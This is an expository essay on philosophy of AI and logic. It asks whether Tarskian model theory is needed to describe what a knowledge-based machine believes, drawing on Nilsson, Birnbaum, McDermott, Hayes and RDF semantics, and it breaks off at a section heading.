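# Is Model-Theoretic Semantics Needed to Say What an Artificial Agent Knows or Believes?

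## What is model-theoretic semantics, and how could it describe a belief?

Model-theoretic semantics is the standard way of giving meaning to the sentences of a formal language. It specifies the possible arrangements of objects and relations in which each sentence is true. It is also called Tarskian semantics, after the logician Alfred Tarski, or denotational semantics. Logicians use it mainly to study which arguments are valid. In artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers stored knowledge in a machine as a list of logical sentences and held that they needed this theory of meaning to say what such a machine knows or believes. Others doubted that it had much to do with belief.

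The idea of a machine that holds its knowledge as sentences goes back to John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who presented it at a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958. McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) describes an "advice taker", a program that people could improve simply by telling it facts in a formal language. The program would deduce the immediate consequences, for instance that someone sitting at a desk at home who wants to be at the airport should walk to the car and drive. This idea grew into logicism, the programme of giving machines knowledge as logical sentences and treating reasoning largely as inference over them. In June 1987 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a workshop on the foundations of AI, planned as eight sessions in which a founder of an approach would present it and a commentator would criticise it (Grantome, 1987). Nils Nilsson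 of Stanford spoke for logic. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (1987) argued that designers who credit a machine with knowledge owe an account of what that means, and that models supply the account. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published his paper in 1991 with a reply, *Rigor mortis* (Birnbaum, 1991), in which Lawrence Birnbaum of Northwestern University objected that such an account leaves out what the machine does with its symbols.

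### From sentences to models

A formal language consists of symbols and a grammar. The symbols include names for objects (a, b), predicates for properties and relations (Blue, Box), variables (x, y) and a small logical vocabulary: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all" and ∃ for "there is". The grammar gives rules for building longer sentences out of shorter ones, with brackets to prevent ambiguity. In English, "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two readings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) points out. In a formal language, it must be written as either (A ∧ B) ∨ C or A ∧ (B ∨ C). At this stage the sentences are only strings of characters, so the predicate "Blue" could just as well be "P7".

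An interpretation gives these strings something to be true or false of. It consists of a collection of objects (the domain, D), an object in D for each name, and a relation on D for each predicate. For a one-place predicate such as Blue, the relation is the set of objects that count as blue. For a two-place predicate such as "is on top of", it is a set of ordered pairs. In symbols, if I is the interpretation, then I(a) is a member of D and I(Blue) is a subset of D.

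Whether a sentence is true in I then depends on a few rules that follow the grammar:

- Blue(a) is true in I when the object I(a) belongs to the set I(Blue).
- ¬φ is true when φ is false.
- φ ∧ ψ is true when φ and ψ are both true, and φ ∨ ψ when at least one of them is.
- φ → ψ is true except when φ is true and ψ is false.
- ∀x Blue(x) is true when every object in D belongs to I(Blue), and ∃x Blue(x) when at least one does.

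Logicians write I ⊨ φ for "φ is true in I". An interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true is a model of that set. (This sense of "model" has nothing to do with the trained systems that AI companies call models.)

A very small world is enough to show how this works. It contains exactly two objects, and the names a and b stand for them throughout. There are two predicates, Blue and Box. Each object can be blue or not, and a box or not, which makes four possibilities per object and 4 × 4 = 16 interpretations in all. Now suppose that a machine has two sentences in its memory:

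∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x)), or "everything blue is a box"

Blue(a), or "a is blue"

The set of sentences in a machine's memory is its knowledge base, Δ for short. The first sentence excludes every interpretation that contains a blue object which is not a box. That strikes out one of the four possibilities for each object and leaves 3 × 3 = 9 interpretations. The second sentence excludes those in which a is not blue. Only one possibility survives for a, which must be both blue and a box, while three survive for b. So Δ has three models:

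| Model | Blue(a) | Box(a) | Blue(b) | Box(b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | true | true | true | true |

"Everything blue is a box" is true in Model 1 even though b is neither blue nor a box there, because only a blue thing that is not a box would make the sentence false.

Box(a) is true in all three models, although it is not one of the two sentences in memory. When every model of Δ makes a sentence φ true, Δ entails φ, and logicians write Δ ⊨ φ, with the same sign as before but a set of sentences on its left. Here Δ ⊨ Box(a). Box(b) is a different matter: it is true in models 2 and 3 and false in model 1. Δ therefore entails neither Box(b) nor ¬Box(b), and whether b is a box stays open. (Two models out of three does not mean a probability of two thirds. The theory attaches no weights to models.)

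Checking every interpretation is easy when there are 16. With ten objects and ten one-place predicates there are already 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and the general definition of entailment covers domains of every size, including infinite ones. Deduction avoids the need to check them. A rule of inference takes sentences of a certain shape and yields a new sentence, and whoever applies it can ignore what the symbols stand for. One rule goes from a general sentence to an instance of it, here from ∀x (Blue(x) → Box(x)) to Blue(a) → Box(a). Another, modus ponens, goes from φ → ψ and φ to ψ, here from Blue(a) → Box(a) and Blue(a) to Box(a). These two steps derive Box(a) without examining any models. When a chain of such steps leads from Δ to φ, logicians write Δ ⊢ φ.

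Deduction and entailment agree when the rules of deduction are both sound and complete. Rules are sound if Δ entails every sentence they derive from it (whenever Δ ⊢ φ, also Δ ⊨ φ). They are complete if they derive every sentence that Δ entails (whenever Δ ⊨ φ, also Δ ⊢ φ). Suppose a programmer working with the two-object world adds a rule that derives "b is blue" from "everything blue is a box" and "b is a box". That rule is unsound, because in model 2 both premises are true and the conclusion is false. Suppose instead that the programmer keeps modus ponens but forgets the rule for instances of general sentences. The machine then can't derive Box(a), though Δ entails it, so its rules are incomplete. First-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not" and "all", has rules that are both sound and complete.

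The blue-box example comes from Nilsson, whose version shows why a machine should deduce anything. He imagines a robot with an instruction to paint an object green whenever the robot's memory contains the sentence that the object is a box. The memory contains "everything blue is a box" and Blue(G17), where G17 is the name of some object. The robot will not paint G17, because its memory entails Box(G17) but does not contain it, and the instruction applies only to sentences in memory. An inference process must write Box(G17) into memory before the robot will paint the object.

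### A set of models as a belief state

To describe a machine's beliefs, we can treat the models of Δ as the ways the world might be, as far as the machine is concerned. Nilsson describes a machine's knowledge this way, saying that its sentences admit a set of models and that this set is the designer's best guess about what the world is. Because the guess may be wrong, he concedes that "beliefs" would be a better word than "knowledge".

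On this description, the machine with the three models believes that a is a box, because a is a box in all three. It has no belief about whether b is a box. When it learns something, it loses models. If it is told that b is blue, only model 3 remains, so it also comes to believe that b is a box without being told so. If it is told instead that b is a box, models 2 and 3 remain and the colour of b is still open. A sentence that Δ already entails removes no models. So on Nilsson's account, the painting robot learns nothing new about the world when it works out Box(G17), even though it now reaches for the brush.

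A description by models also leaves out the exact wording of the sentences. Suppose a second machine stores Blue(a), Box(a) and Blue(b) → Box(b). In a world with only these two objects, its sentences have the same three models as the first machine's, so the two machines are in the same belief state even though they share only one sentence. If both receive the painting instruction, the second will paint a at once, while the first will do nothing until it has made its two deductions. A description by models is use-independent in the sense that one can give it without referring to what the agent does with its symbols. Much of the disagreement between Nilsson and Birnbaum is about whether this is a merit or a defect.

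Philosophers had arrived at much the same picture without machines. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) the logician Jaakko Hintikka interpreted talk of knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds, complete ways that things could be. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote his later statement of the basic assumption: to attribute an attitude to someone is to divide the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that are incompatible with it. An agent believes p when p is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. In symbols, let B stand for "the agent believes that" and let R(w) be the set of worlds compatible with what the agent believes in world w. Then:

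Bp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world w′ in R(w).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates the corresponding definition for knowledge with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard may or may not contain a hen, and may or may not contain a dog, which makes four worlds. The hen clucks constantly and the dog never barks. In the actual world, there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot tell this world from the one with both animals, but she can tell it from the two without a hen, which are silent. There is a hen in both of the worlds she cannot tell apart, so she knows that there is a hen. Only one of them has a dog, so whether there is a dog is an open question for her, as Box(b) is for the machine.

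An agent's knowledge never rules out the actual world, because nobody can know what is false. An agent's beliefs, however, can rule it out. For example, if b is blue and not a box, none of the three models in the table matches the actual world, and the machine's belief that everything blue is a box is mistaken.

Hintikka's version differs from Nilsson's in two ways. First, it does not mention sentences in the agent's memory, so it applies whatever form Zoe stores her information about hens in, and it would apply equally to an agent that stores no sentences. Second, it uses worlds, which are not quite the same as interpretations. The first row of the table, in which b is not a box, can be read in two ways. On the first reading, "Box" has its usual meaning and b is something else, such as a ball. On the second, b is unchanged but "Box" stands for a set that leaves b out. The choice of reading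 does not affect what Δ entails, but it matters for describing a belief, because only the first reading gives a way the world might be. The facts vary from one possible world to another while the meanings of the words stay fixed, so using possible worlds presupposes that the words already have meanings.

### Two questions about meaning

A semantic theory says which meanings the symbols of a language have, while a metasemantic theory explains what it is about the language's users that gives the symbols those meanings. The philosopher David Lewis warned in 1970 that mixing these two topics only creates confusion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* takes up his distinction. The entry compares the two kinds of theory to two tasks for an anthropologist studying table manners. One is to record which actions at the table a community considers rude. The other is to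 explain how the community came to have those rules rather than others, which even a perfect list of the rules would not do.

An interpretation on which "Box" stands for the set of boxes answers the first question about one of the machine's symbols. It doesn't answer the second question, which asks why this interpretation is the right one for the machine rather than one on which "Box" stands for the set of chairs. Hintikka's definition has the same limit. It also appears circular, because it explains what an agent believes in terms of the worlds compatible with what the agent believes. This circularity would be a serious fault in a theory of what makes something a believer, but it is harmless in a notation for stating what a given believer believes.

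Researchers disagree about how much to expect of model theory. Robert Kowalski, one of the originators of logic programming, gives it two functions in *Logic without Model Theory*, to define logical consequence and to explain how language relates to experience. He judges it only a partial success at the first and a failure at the second. David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist who wrote the opening essay of the 1991 journal volume, is more lenient. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, treats model theory as a theory of validity that was never supposed to explain what the user of a language has in mind, so he doesn't count its failure to do so as a weakness. If Kirsh is right, a logicist who wants to know why a machine's symbols are about boxes has to look somewhere else.

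Some philosophers use possible worlds to describe a person's beliefs but think something else makes the person have those beliefs. Schwarz, in *Epistemic Counterparts 3*, thinks it would be crazy to suppose that facts about other worlds ultimately make a person believe something. In his view, a person believes something because they are in a state with the right functional profile, roughly one that plays a certain part in perception, inference and action. He uses sets of worlds as a middle step because, he argues, it is easier to say which functional profile goes with a set of worlds than to find one for each sentence that might follow "she believes that".

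### Three senses of "needed"

The word "needed" is ambiguous in a related way. Birnbaum summarizes the logicist position as the view that one needs model-theoretic semantics to explain what an agent's knowledge or belief consists in, "and thus to specify precisely what a given agent knows or believes". This view combines two claims. The constitutive claim is that model-theoretic semantics explains what it is for an agent to believe something. The descriptive claim is that one needs it to state exactly what an agent believes.

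Despite the "thus", the descriptive claim could be true even if the constitutive claim is false. A navigator needs latitude and longitude, or something equivalent, to state exactly where a ship is, but the coordinates aren't what makes the ship be there. Sets of models might likewise be the only exact way to state an agent's beliefs, while something else, such as the functional profile Schwarz has in mind, makes it the case that the agent has them. A critic of the constitutive claim therefore has to show that having a belief consists in something else, whereas a critic of the descriptive claim has to produce another way of stating beliefs that is at least as exact.

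The design claim is more modest. It is that model-theoretic semantics is needed, or at least useful, for checking and improving a system one is building. Birnbaum reports that logicists often turn to this claim when their colleagues cannot see what difference the other two make. They then recommend the theory as an aid to solving problems of representation or as a way to prove things about a program. For example, the programmer who wrote the unsound rule from earlier, which let the machine go from "b is a box" to "b is blue", can find the mistake by writing down model 2, without needing an opinion on whether the machine believes anything. Birnbaum doubts that most of what one could prove this way would be interesting, and he calls it a matter of taste whether the theory helps people think up good representations.

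Many defenders of logic in AI have relied mainly on something like the design claim. Israel (1993), in *The Role(s) of Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes logic as a source of languages for artificial reasoners from logic as a source of tools for analysing them, and considers the second role more important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), McCarthy felt that formalising a reasoning problem in logic helps one understand it, even if the finished program never proves a theorem. His programme rested on the stronger claim that nobody will manage to implement reasoning about a domain without a logical account of it, which makes logic strictly necessary for design. The entry calls this claim controversial and gives machine learning as the obvious difficulty, since what training produces typically has no discernible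 relation to logic.

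## Why did some AI researchers hold that it is required?

Nilsson's argument concerns machines that store sentences. He expected the most versatile machines to hold their knowledge in this form because, as McCarthy had pointed out, a stored sentence can serve purposes that nobody had in mind when writing it. He also wanted a language at least as expressive as first-order logic. A designer may know that a block is blue or green without knowing which, or that some box is green without knowing which box, and weaker languages often cannot express this. These points support logic only as a notation. Models become relevant when the designer claims that the machine knows the facts its sentences express.

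### From G011 to the designer's guess

Suppose that a machine has this formula in its memory:

∀x (Box(x) → Green(x))

An English speaker reads it as "all boxes are green". Nilsson warns the designer not to conclude from this that the machine believes all boxes are green. Names such as Box and Green remind people what a predicate is for, but they "aren't mnemonic for the machine", and the designer could just as well have written:

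∀x (G011(x) → G023(x))

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer who credits a machine with knowledge has to explain what that means.
2. A formula in memory does not by itself show that the machine believes anything about boxes, because its predicates could have any names.
3. So the explanation must connect the formulas with the world.
4. The models of the knowledge base Δ make this connection.
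5. So for a machine to know about the world is for its sentences to have models that together make up the designer's best guess about the world.

The point about names is right. If a programmer replaces "Box" with "G011" everywhere in the machine, including its rules and the program that processes its camera images, the machine works exactly as before, so the English word isn't what makes a formula a belief about boxes. But the replacement also preserves the conclusions the machine draws, the objects its camera responds to and the actions it takes, and any of these could be what gives G011 its meaning. The argument therefore refutes only people who rely on readable names.

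Renaming doesn't change the models either. The formula with Box is true in an interpretation when the set assigned to Box lies inside the set assigned to Green, and the formula with G011 is true under the same condition on G011 and G023, so neither condition involves boxes in particular. For a set of models to amount to a belief about boxes, something has to determine which sets the predicates stand for. In Nilsson's account, the designer does this.

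### The machine, the world and the designer

Nilsson treats the machine and the world as two finite-state machines, systems that are always in one of a finite number of states. The machine receives an input S from the world and returns an action A. M is the machine's state, and W is the world's. Four functions describe how the machine and the world interact. The examples below imagine a robot that closes doors.

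| Function | What it maps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| see | W → S | An open door, D4, produces a certain camera signal |
| mem | S × M → M | On receiving the signal, the robot adds Open(D4) to its memory |
| act | S × M → A | With Open(D4) in memory, the robot pushes D4 |
| effect | A × W → W | The push leaves D4 closed |

The function *see* specifies which states of the world the machine cannot tell apart. If two states differ only in what lies behind a wall, *see* maps both to the same input. The function *mem* covers reasoning as well as perception, since it can add sentences to Δ that follow from those already there, without new input.

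Nilsson then assumes that the world is a mathematical structure of objects, functions and relations, which he admits is "perhaps unusual". The designer never knows what these are, or what *see* and *effect* are, and so has to guess. Nilsson calls the guess a conceptualisation. He stresses that the designer invents its objects, much as scientists invent descriptions of nature and refine them until they serve their purpose. We can be fairly confident about chairs and houses, but the Peloponnesian War, π and truth are more arbitrary choices, and a different guess might have worked equally well. According to Birnbaum, Nilsson went further in his talk at the 1987 workshop, asserting that "the conceptualization is the world!" and adding that a designer should change it wherever it fails to match and the mismatch matters.

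The designer invents some objects and relations, names them, and writes sentences that are true of them. The invented structure is the intended model of these sentences. Nilsson thinks it important that the designer have this model firmly in mind, even if it is never written down. The sentences usually have other models, so the designer adds more sentences until any remaining models differ from the intended one only in ways that don't matter for the machine's purposes.

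The designer also uses the models to decide which inferences to allow. If the designer has no idea which model is the actual world, the machine should draw only sound inferences, because an unsound one could rule out a model that the designer still considers possible. If the designer thinks some models are better guesses than others but cannot express this in further sentences, Nilsson allows unsound inferences that favour the better guesses, and he gives McCarthy's technique of circumscription as an example.

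Nilsson points out, however, that inside the machine *act* responds to sentences only as strings of symbols and "is not a function of the models of these sentences!" The door robot pushes D4 because its memory contains the string Open(D4), regardless of which set anyone assigns to Open.

### What the argument establishes

Any consistent set of sentences has models, even one printed in a book that nobody reads. Nilsson's definition therefore depends mainly on the requirement that the models be the designer's best guess about the world, which is a requirement about the designer's mind.

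This causes trouble as soon as the machine learns something by itself. Suppose the door robot finds D4 open one night and adds Open(D4) to its memory. The designer is asleep at home and thinks D4 is shut. The robot's models are then not the designer's guess, yet it is natural to say the robot believes the door is open. A defender of Nilsson could reply that the designer has guessed something more general, namely that the camera and *mem* will put Open(D4) into memory when D4 is open. But then what the robot believes about D4 depends on a connection between the signal and the door, which is a different theory of meaning.

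Suppose that two designers independently build identical machines, both of which store ∀x (G011(x) → G023(x)). One designer uses the predicates for boxes and green things, the other for whales and mammals. By Nilsson's definition, the machines have different beliefs, although they would behave identically in any situation. This isn't absurd, because a machine's meanings may come from the people who made it, just as two navies can use the same flag for different signals. But this account can't be a general theory of belief, because it explains the machine's belief by a person's belief and leaves open what makes the second designer's own belief a belief about whales.

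So Nilsson's argument shows that designers must give an account, and it offers one, but it does not establish the constitutive claim. He writes cautiously that there are different views of what it means for a machine to believe the facts its sentences express, and he calls his own "the view that I favor". He also narrowed his demand between the 1987 draft and the article published in 1991. In the draft, he demands an account from anyone who claims that a machine has "knowledge". In the published article, as Birnbaum quotes it, he demands one only from those who claim "declarative knowledge", which is knowledge stored as sentences, so the demand does not apply to people whose machines store no knowledge that way.

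Birnbaum agrees that designers should give an account, but he sees a "leap of faith" in the next step. Logicians developed the theory of interpretations for other purposes, such as proving that methods of inference are sound and complete, and he finds no argument in Nilsson that the same theory explains belief. The descriptive claim is somewhat stronger, since the models of Δ determine exactly what follows from the machine's sentences and what remains open. But to show that models are *needed* for this, a logicist would have to show that nothing else would work.

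### Hayes on what a symbol means

Patrick Hayes, another prominent logicist, relied less on the designer's private intentions. His 1979 "Naive physics manifesto" defended studying how well a representation captures what people know, independently of the processes that might use it. In a passage that Birnbaum quotes, Hayes says that a symbol, or "token", means a certain concept if, in every model of the whole theory, the token stands for something we would accept as an instance of that concept in the state of affairs the model represents.

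A theory that consists only of "everything blue is a box" and "a is blue" shows how demanding this is. The predicate Box can stand for the set of boxes in one model and the set of chairs in another. Both sentences are still true in the second model if Blue stands for the set of blue chairs and the name a for one of them. Nobody would accept a chair as an instance of a box, so by Hayes's test, Box does not mean *box* in this theory. To get closer, someone writing the theory has to add sentences that are false of chairs, for example that every box has an inside and that things inside a box move when it moves. These sentences contain further tokens, such as Inside, which need sentences of their own.

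On this account, a token gets its meaning from the whole theory in which it occurs. Nilsson relies on the same idea when he remarks in passing that his readable predicates have roughly their intended meanings only if Δ contains enough other sentences about them. This gives a stronger reason to care about models than the designer's state of mind does, because anyone can inspect the sentences in a machine's memory.

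Hayes's test still requires someone who already knows what a box is to look at the models and decide whether the things in them are boxes. We can use the test to check whether a theory captures a concept that people have, but we have to assume that they have it. Whether any number of sentences could exclude every unwanted model is a separate question.

### "No other candidate"

Nilsson gives no argument that rival accounts must fail. Birnbaum found one in "A critique of pure reason", a 1987 attack on logicism by Drew McDermott of Yale. Birnbaum paraphrases the logicists' argument as "You have a better theory?" and quotes McDermott's account of it: a notation needs some semantics, and Tarski's is the one to use "because there is no other candidate".

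Birnbaum admits that he has no alternative theory, or at least none that would satisfy a logicist, but replies that the absence of an alternative "does not make a bad theory good". He compares defining belief at that stage of research to defining life a hundred years earlier, when biologists would have been wiser to wait for their science to progress. His reply is fair, because even if having only one known theory may be a reason to work with it, the correct theory could be one that nobody has thought of yet.

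The word "semantics" also has two senses in this argument. A notation must have a semantics in the sense that something must give its symbols their meaning. Tarski's theory is a semantics in the technical sense that it assigns truth conditions to sentences. Birnbaum puts the word in quotation marks throughout his paper because the technical theory may or may not be a correct account of what mental representations mean. Tarski's theory had little competition as a source of truth conditions for first-order sentences, but it had an obvious rival as an explanation of why a machine's symbol is about boxes. That rival was functional role, the part the symbol plays in the machine's reasoning, perception and action.

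Logicists made a similar argument for logic itself. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), a memo from McCarthy's computer files, calls logic "the only game in town". Its author bets that anyone who devises a new formalism for general common-sense knowledge will reintroduce most of logic. The bet is about notation and inference, so a logicist could win it and still be wrong about where the symbols get their meaning. The memo also concedes that nobody had yet written down what people know apart from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism.

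McDermott's paper attracted attention partly because he had been a logicist himself. In *On McDermott's First Critique*, Israel (1987) compared him to a disillusioned Communist, though one too reasonable to become a fanatic on the other side. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) largely agreed with him that most reasoning is not deduction. Others wanted him to go further. In *Searching Beyond Reason*, Bobrow and Stefik (1987) likened him to a child who has worked out that there is no Santa Claus and hopes someone will find a flaw in the reasoning. Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, found the critique valuable but "somewhat superficial".

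The main target of these exchanges was deduction. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), another memo from McCarthy's files, quotes McDermott's complaint that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". The memo answers that what matters is which inferences a machine can usefully carry out as deductions. For example, a programmer may look at an ALGOL program and see that it checks whether a number is prime. This inference became a deduction only when somebody invented a formal semantics for ALGOL, and the memo treats this as crucial for designing systems that work with programs. The case for semantics here rests on what it lets designers build, as did McDermott's own defense of it nine years before his critique.

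### Semantics as a designer's tool

McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, recommends model-theoretic semantics to people who design representations. He considers the objection that people do not carry Tarskian semantics around in their heads. He agrees that they don't, and adds that even the "wildest denotationalist" has never wanted to put it in a robot's head. The semantics is a tool for the people who analyse the robot's representations.

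His first example uses a predicate called PTRANS, for physical transfer. In a simplified notation, PTRANS(x, y, u, v) is true when x has at some time moved y from place u to place v, and At(y, v) is true when y has at some time been at v. These definitions may seem to add nothing, but they commit the designer to something definite, so that one can ask whether a rule leads from truths to truths. Here is one that does:

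If PTRANS(x, y, u, v), then At(y, v).

If someone has at some time moved a vase to the hall, the vase has at some time been in the hall. Now the designer wants to add that nothing moves unless someone moves it, and tries the following:

If At(y, w), w ≠ v, and x has never moved y to v, then not At(y, v).

Suppose a potter makes a vase in the kitchen and Ben later carries it to the hall. Let x be Ben, y the vase, v the kitchen and w the hall. The vase has been in the hall, the hall is not the kitchen, and Ben has never moved the vase to the kitchen. The rule therefore implies that the vase has never been in the kitchen, but it was made there. So the rule is unsound, even though the vase never moved by itself.

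McDermott attributes the fault to the lack of any relation in time between the move and the conclusion. "Not At(y, v)" means that y has never been at v and never will be, which is far more than the designer intended. He considers this a strong reason to extend the language so that it can refer to particular times and events. The designer could then write that if y is somewhere else at one time and at v at a later time, someone moved y to v in between, which is true of the vase.

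His second example concerns AMORD, a system that Johan de Kleer, Jon Doyle, Guy Steele and Gerald Sussman described in 1977. Its rules have the form a → b, and the system adds b to its memory once it has inferred a. To make such a system work backwards from a goal, users define a symbol SHOW. One rule leads from SHOW(q) to SHOW(p) if p would establish q. Another deals with conjunctions. Given the goal SHOW(p ∧ q), the system sets the goal SHOW(p) and, once it has p, the goal SHOW(q). When it has both, it infers p ∧ q.

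These rules look reasonable, but nobody has defined what makes SHOW(p) true. Perhaps SHOW(p) means that the system is currently interested in whether p is true. McDermott asks what SHOW(On(X, Block1)) would then mean, where X is a variable. It seems wrong to say that the system is interested, for every object, in whether that object is on Block 1.

The question matters when an insurance company uses AMORD for its database and includes this rule:

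SHOW(Health(JohnDoe, x)) → DO(CancelPolicy(JohnDoe))

It apparently means that if anyone takes an interest in John Doe's health, the company should cancel his policy. (McDermott calls this perverse but not inconceivable for an insurance company.) An employee who wants to know whose health is bad then enters:

SHOW(Health(z, Bad))

AMORD compares the employee's goal with the condition of the rule. They match if z is John Doe and x is Bad, so the rule applies and John Doe loses his policy, although nobody asked about him. The cancellation would follow if the goal meant "for every person, I want to know whether that person's health is bad", because that covers John Doe. The employee actually means "I want to find people whose health is bad", which doesn't cover him, but AMORD proceeds as if the goal had the first meaning. McDermott concludes that AMORD is "unanalyzable at a crucial point", though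 not worthless, and that only the user's caution keeps it from producing nonsense.

McDermott is harsher about KRL, a representation language by Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd. He calls it a castle in the air because its notation has no denotation, and he asks who could tell whether two of its expressions conflict. He is less critical of MYCIN, a program for medical consultation, because its rules are mostly used just to infer statements from conditions with a fairly precise meaning.

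McDermott expected colleagues to object that the only test of a program is whether it works. He answered that people also have to understand it, because a practical program is never finished and they would like to add an expert's new rule without spoiling the old ones. This is his best reason for the design claim. If every rule is true and every inference is sound, adding another true rule can't lead to a false conclusion, however the rules interact. The reason is weaker for rules of thumb, such as the rule that you may use your car for a trip if you have keys and petrol and nothing rules it out. A new fact, such as the theft of your tyres, should block the conclusion. McDermott acknowledged that the theory of such rules still needed work.

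### Is it the only tool, and how good is it?

A designer can want a precise semantics without wanting truth conditions for every symbol. In *Admissible State Semantics for Representational Systems*, Doyle (1983) agrees that without a clear semantics one can't tell whether two representations mean the same thing, or whether an inference introduces a new assumption. But he objects to translating every representation into logic, because many of a machine's representations concern the machine itself, and their translations become too complicated for designers or users to follow.

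Doyle instead assigns to each possible item d in memory a set I(d) of the complete memory states in which d may occur. If d must always appear with another item e, then I(d) is the set of all states that contain e, and if d must never appear with e, it is the set of all states that don't. A state S is admissible only if it belongs to I(d) for every item d in S. One could give AMORD's goals a meaning of this kind by requiring every state that contains SHOW(p ∧ q) to contain SHOW(p) as well. This definition is exact and doesn't depend on whether a goal is true. By 1983, then, there was an alternative to model theory for some representations, though Doyle kept ordinary model theory for representations of external things, such as diseases and geological formations.

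Birnbaum doubts the value of the tool on different grounds. He cites an argument from software engineering that proving that programs meet their formal specifications is unlikely to be possible or useful, and he sees no reason to expect AI programs to be easier to verify. He also quotes Peter Patel-Schneider, who complained in 1985 about systems that stop a theorem prover after a set time. Patel-Schneider thought that such systems cannot have an adequate semantics and that designers should therefore avoid them. Birnbaum concludes instead that designers should keep such shortcuts and drop the semantics.

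Neither conclusion follows. McDermott had distinguished the inferences that a system's rules allow from those that a particular procedure draws. A time limit reduces the number of conclusions the prover reaches but doesn't make any of them false, so the prover remains sound and becomes less complete. Model theory supplies the standard for both judgements. It can't predict which conclusions the prover will miss, because that depends on the procedure.

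Doubts about proofs don't weaken McDermott's examples, because he found both faults without proving anything. He put the rules into English and thought about what they would imply. This also supports Birnbaum's argument that plain language often exposes mistakes faster than formulas do. Birnbaum quotes Kenneth Forbus, who worked on reasoning about physical systems, as saying that bugs usually take more work to find in axioms than in English. To catch the mistake about the vase, the designer had to decide that At means "has at some time been at", but did not have to mention sets. McDermott's examples are good evidence that designers should settle what their symbols mean, but weaker evidence that they need model theory to do it.

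### Model theory in a web standard

The design claim has had a long practical trial in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a language for publishing data on the web that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains. Hayes is a former editor of its formal semantics, and Patel-Schneider is a current one. The latest version, W3C's *RDF 1.2 Semantics* (2026), is a candidate recommendation dated 7 April 2026, a stage at which W3C gathers experience from implementers. The latest full recommendation is RDF 1.1, from 2014. Under W3C's *RDF & SPARQL Working Group Charter* (2025), the group revising the standard has until 30 April 2027.

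An RDF statement has three parts, such as "Alice hasChild Monica". That statement is true in an interpretation when the pair of Alice and Monica belongs to the relation that the interpretation assigns to hasChild. A statement may also contain a blank node, written _:x, which stands for something that exists without identifying it, so "Alice hasChild _:x" means that Alice has a child.

In W3C's example of what can go wrong with blank nodes, Alice's only child is Monica and Bob's only child is Ruth. "Alice hasChild _:x" and "Bob hasChild _:x" are each true on their own. But if they share the same blank node, together they mean that Alice and Bob have a child in common, which is false. A programmer who pastes two files together can cause this error if both files use the label _:x, so W3C tells programmers to rename the labels first. The problem resembles the one in AMORD, where nobody had settled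 what a variable meant, except that here the truth conditions settle what the blank node means.

The semantics also shows where a set of inference rules falls short. Suppose that a database contains these statements:

- Being someone's mother is a special case of some relation, _:b.
- Whoever stands in the relation _:b to something is a person.
- Ann is the mother of Carl.

Ann is a person in every model of these statements, so they entail that she is one. The obvious rules can't derive this, because they would first have to produce "Ann _:b Carl", and RDF doesn't allow a blank node in the middle position. W3C describes a more general syntax that does allow it. Herman ter Horst proved completeness results for the rules of RDF 1.1, but for version 1.2 W3C only postulates that the rules are complete. Birnbaum might see some support in this, since W3C has moved the standard forward without the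 proof.

People who check the standard also use the definitions. In May 2026 a reviewer who signs as Michael sent W3C two sets of comments. *Feedback (Part 1)* (2026) suggests listing two more statements about a new class and shows that this would not change the semantics, because both already follow from the existing axioms and conditions. In *Feedback (Part 2)* (2026), the reviewer points out that two official tests can succeed only under one of the standard's richer notions of entailment, and asks W3C to label them accordingly. These corrections are small, but they are the kind McDermott had in mind, and the reviewer could make them without running a program.

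W3C makes only modest claims for model theory. In an earlier version of the standard, it described the "chief utility" of a formal semantics as a technical way to determine when inferences preserve truth, not a deep analysis of the things the language describes. The 2026 version does not require programs to draw any inferences, and it permits logically invalid steps where people can ensure truth by other means. W3C also counts how names acquire their meanings in use among the "social issues" that this version does not govern.

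## Does it leave out how the agent uses its symbols?

Birnbaum's main objection is that a description by models ignores what the agent does with its symbols and therefore misses part of what the agent knows. He doesn't set it out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. If model-theoretic semantics says what an agent believes, then two agents whose sentences have the same models believe the same things.
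2. Two such agents can differ in which problems they solve, what they learn and how they act.
3. Some of these differences are differences in what the agents know or believe.
4. So model-theoretic semantics does not fully say what an agent believes.

Step 1 follows directly from the theory. Birnbaum's evidence mostly supports step 2, while the logicists' best replies concern step 3.

Birnbaum thinks the logicists' most important contribution was perhaps to show that thinking depends on what we know and on the concepts in which we express it, although he gives some of the credit to researchers with no special commitment to logic, such as Edward Feigenbaum and Allen Newell. But he complains that the dream of a "completely use-independent characterization of knowledge" then drew logicists away from studying the content of thought and towards the formal properties of deduction.

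Birnbaum gives the example of a friend who was planning a one-semester introduction to AI for graduate students. The friend proposed topics such as learning and planning, but a colleague thought Herbrand's theorem, a result about proofs in first-order logic, was one of the most important things to teach. Birnbaum admits it would be unfair to judge all logicists by this colleague. Nilsson, for one, called inventing a suitable conceptualisation the most important part of the AI problem. In any case, logicists could be right about what belief is even if their priorities were wrong, so the objection has to rest on other evidence.

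### Green's axioms

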